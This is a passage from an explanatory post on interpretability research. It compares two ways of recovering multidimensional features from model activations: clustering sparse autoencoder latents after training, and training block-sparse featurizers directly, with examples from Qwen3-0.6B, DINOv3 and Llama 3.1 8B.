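Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length. A row with a single nonzero entry scores 0, and a row of equal entries scores 1. With $n = 16{,}384$, a row with ten equal entries and zeros elsewhere scores 0.017. A high score means a latent interacts with many others at similar strength, though a latent that interacts equally with everything would score highest.

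For each candidate, Dooms and Gauderis combine the ten strongest entries into one weighted sum of latents. Because this sum is a quadratic function of $x$, an eigendecomposition gives the three directions on which it depends most. They project the activations onto these directions and look at the plot. The projection is linear, so any curve in the plot was already in the model's activations. A latent can also appear in several groups, which neither a BSF nor most clustering algorithms allow.

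They applied this to layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and inspected about 50 candidates by eye. Roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year and a triangle for different senses of "new". Engels and colleagues found circles at a far lower rate, but counting any nonlinear structure is a much looser standard, and the 50 candidates had already been filtered. Another plot had words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other, which looks like two unrelated features in one subspace. They did not intervene on the model or score the shapes.

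Dooms and Gauderis compared their autoencoders with an ordinary TopK SAE only on reconstruction error, so it is unknown whether clustering that SAE's latents would have found the same shapes.

### Choosing between them

The strongest argument for learning the groups in training is that BSF training doesn't favor spreading a feature such as a circle over ten latents, so a researcher doesn't need a similarity measure or a threshold to reassemble it. In the only direct comparison, the BSF also recovered more of each feature than clustering afterwards did, and it held up better when features occurred together.

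But someone has to choose a single block size before training. A feature that needs four dimensions can't fit into a block of three. Blocks that are too large can absorb unrelated features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three one-dimensional features in one block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the largest blocks made up most of the selections because they had larger norms on average. Correcting for size caused the smallest blocks to be selected too often, and a fixed penalty on larger blocks also failed.

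Every block has $b$ dimensions by design, even if the model represents only single directions. A block is therefore no better evidence of a multidimensional feature than a cluster is, and each block still needs the tests for separability and mixtures.

Changing the block size also requires retraining. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers to compare settings on one layer of DINOv3. With clustering, a researcher can change the threshold and rerun the search on the same SAE. An exact neighbour search takes about a day on one GPU even for the largest published dictionaries. Clustering also works on the hundreds of SAEs already available for open language models, whose latents other researchers may have labelled or used in experiments. But retraining can be quick for small models. The simplest bilinear autoencoder for Qwen3-0.6B took about ten minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

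For a vision model without a good SAE, the evidence favours training a BSF. For a language model that already has a good SAE, clustering is still the sensible place to start, because it takes little compute and has found a plane where interventions change the model's answers. It is still unclear whether BSFs would do better than clustering in language models. One could train a BSF and an SAE of equal size on the same activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Bhalla and colleagues have nine labelled manifolds, and compare how much of each manifold a single block and a single cluster recover.
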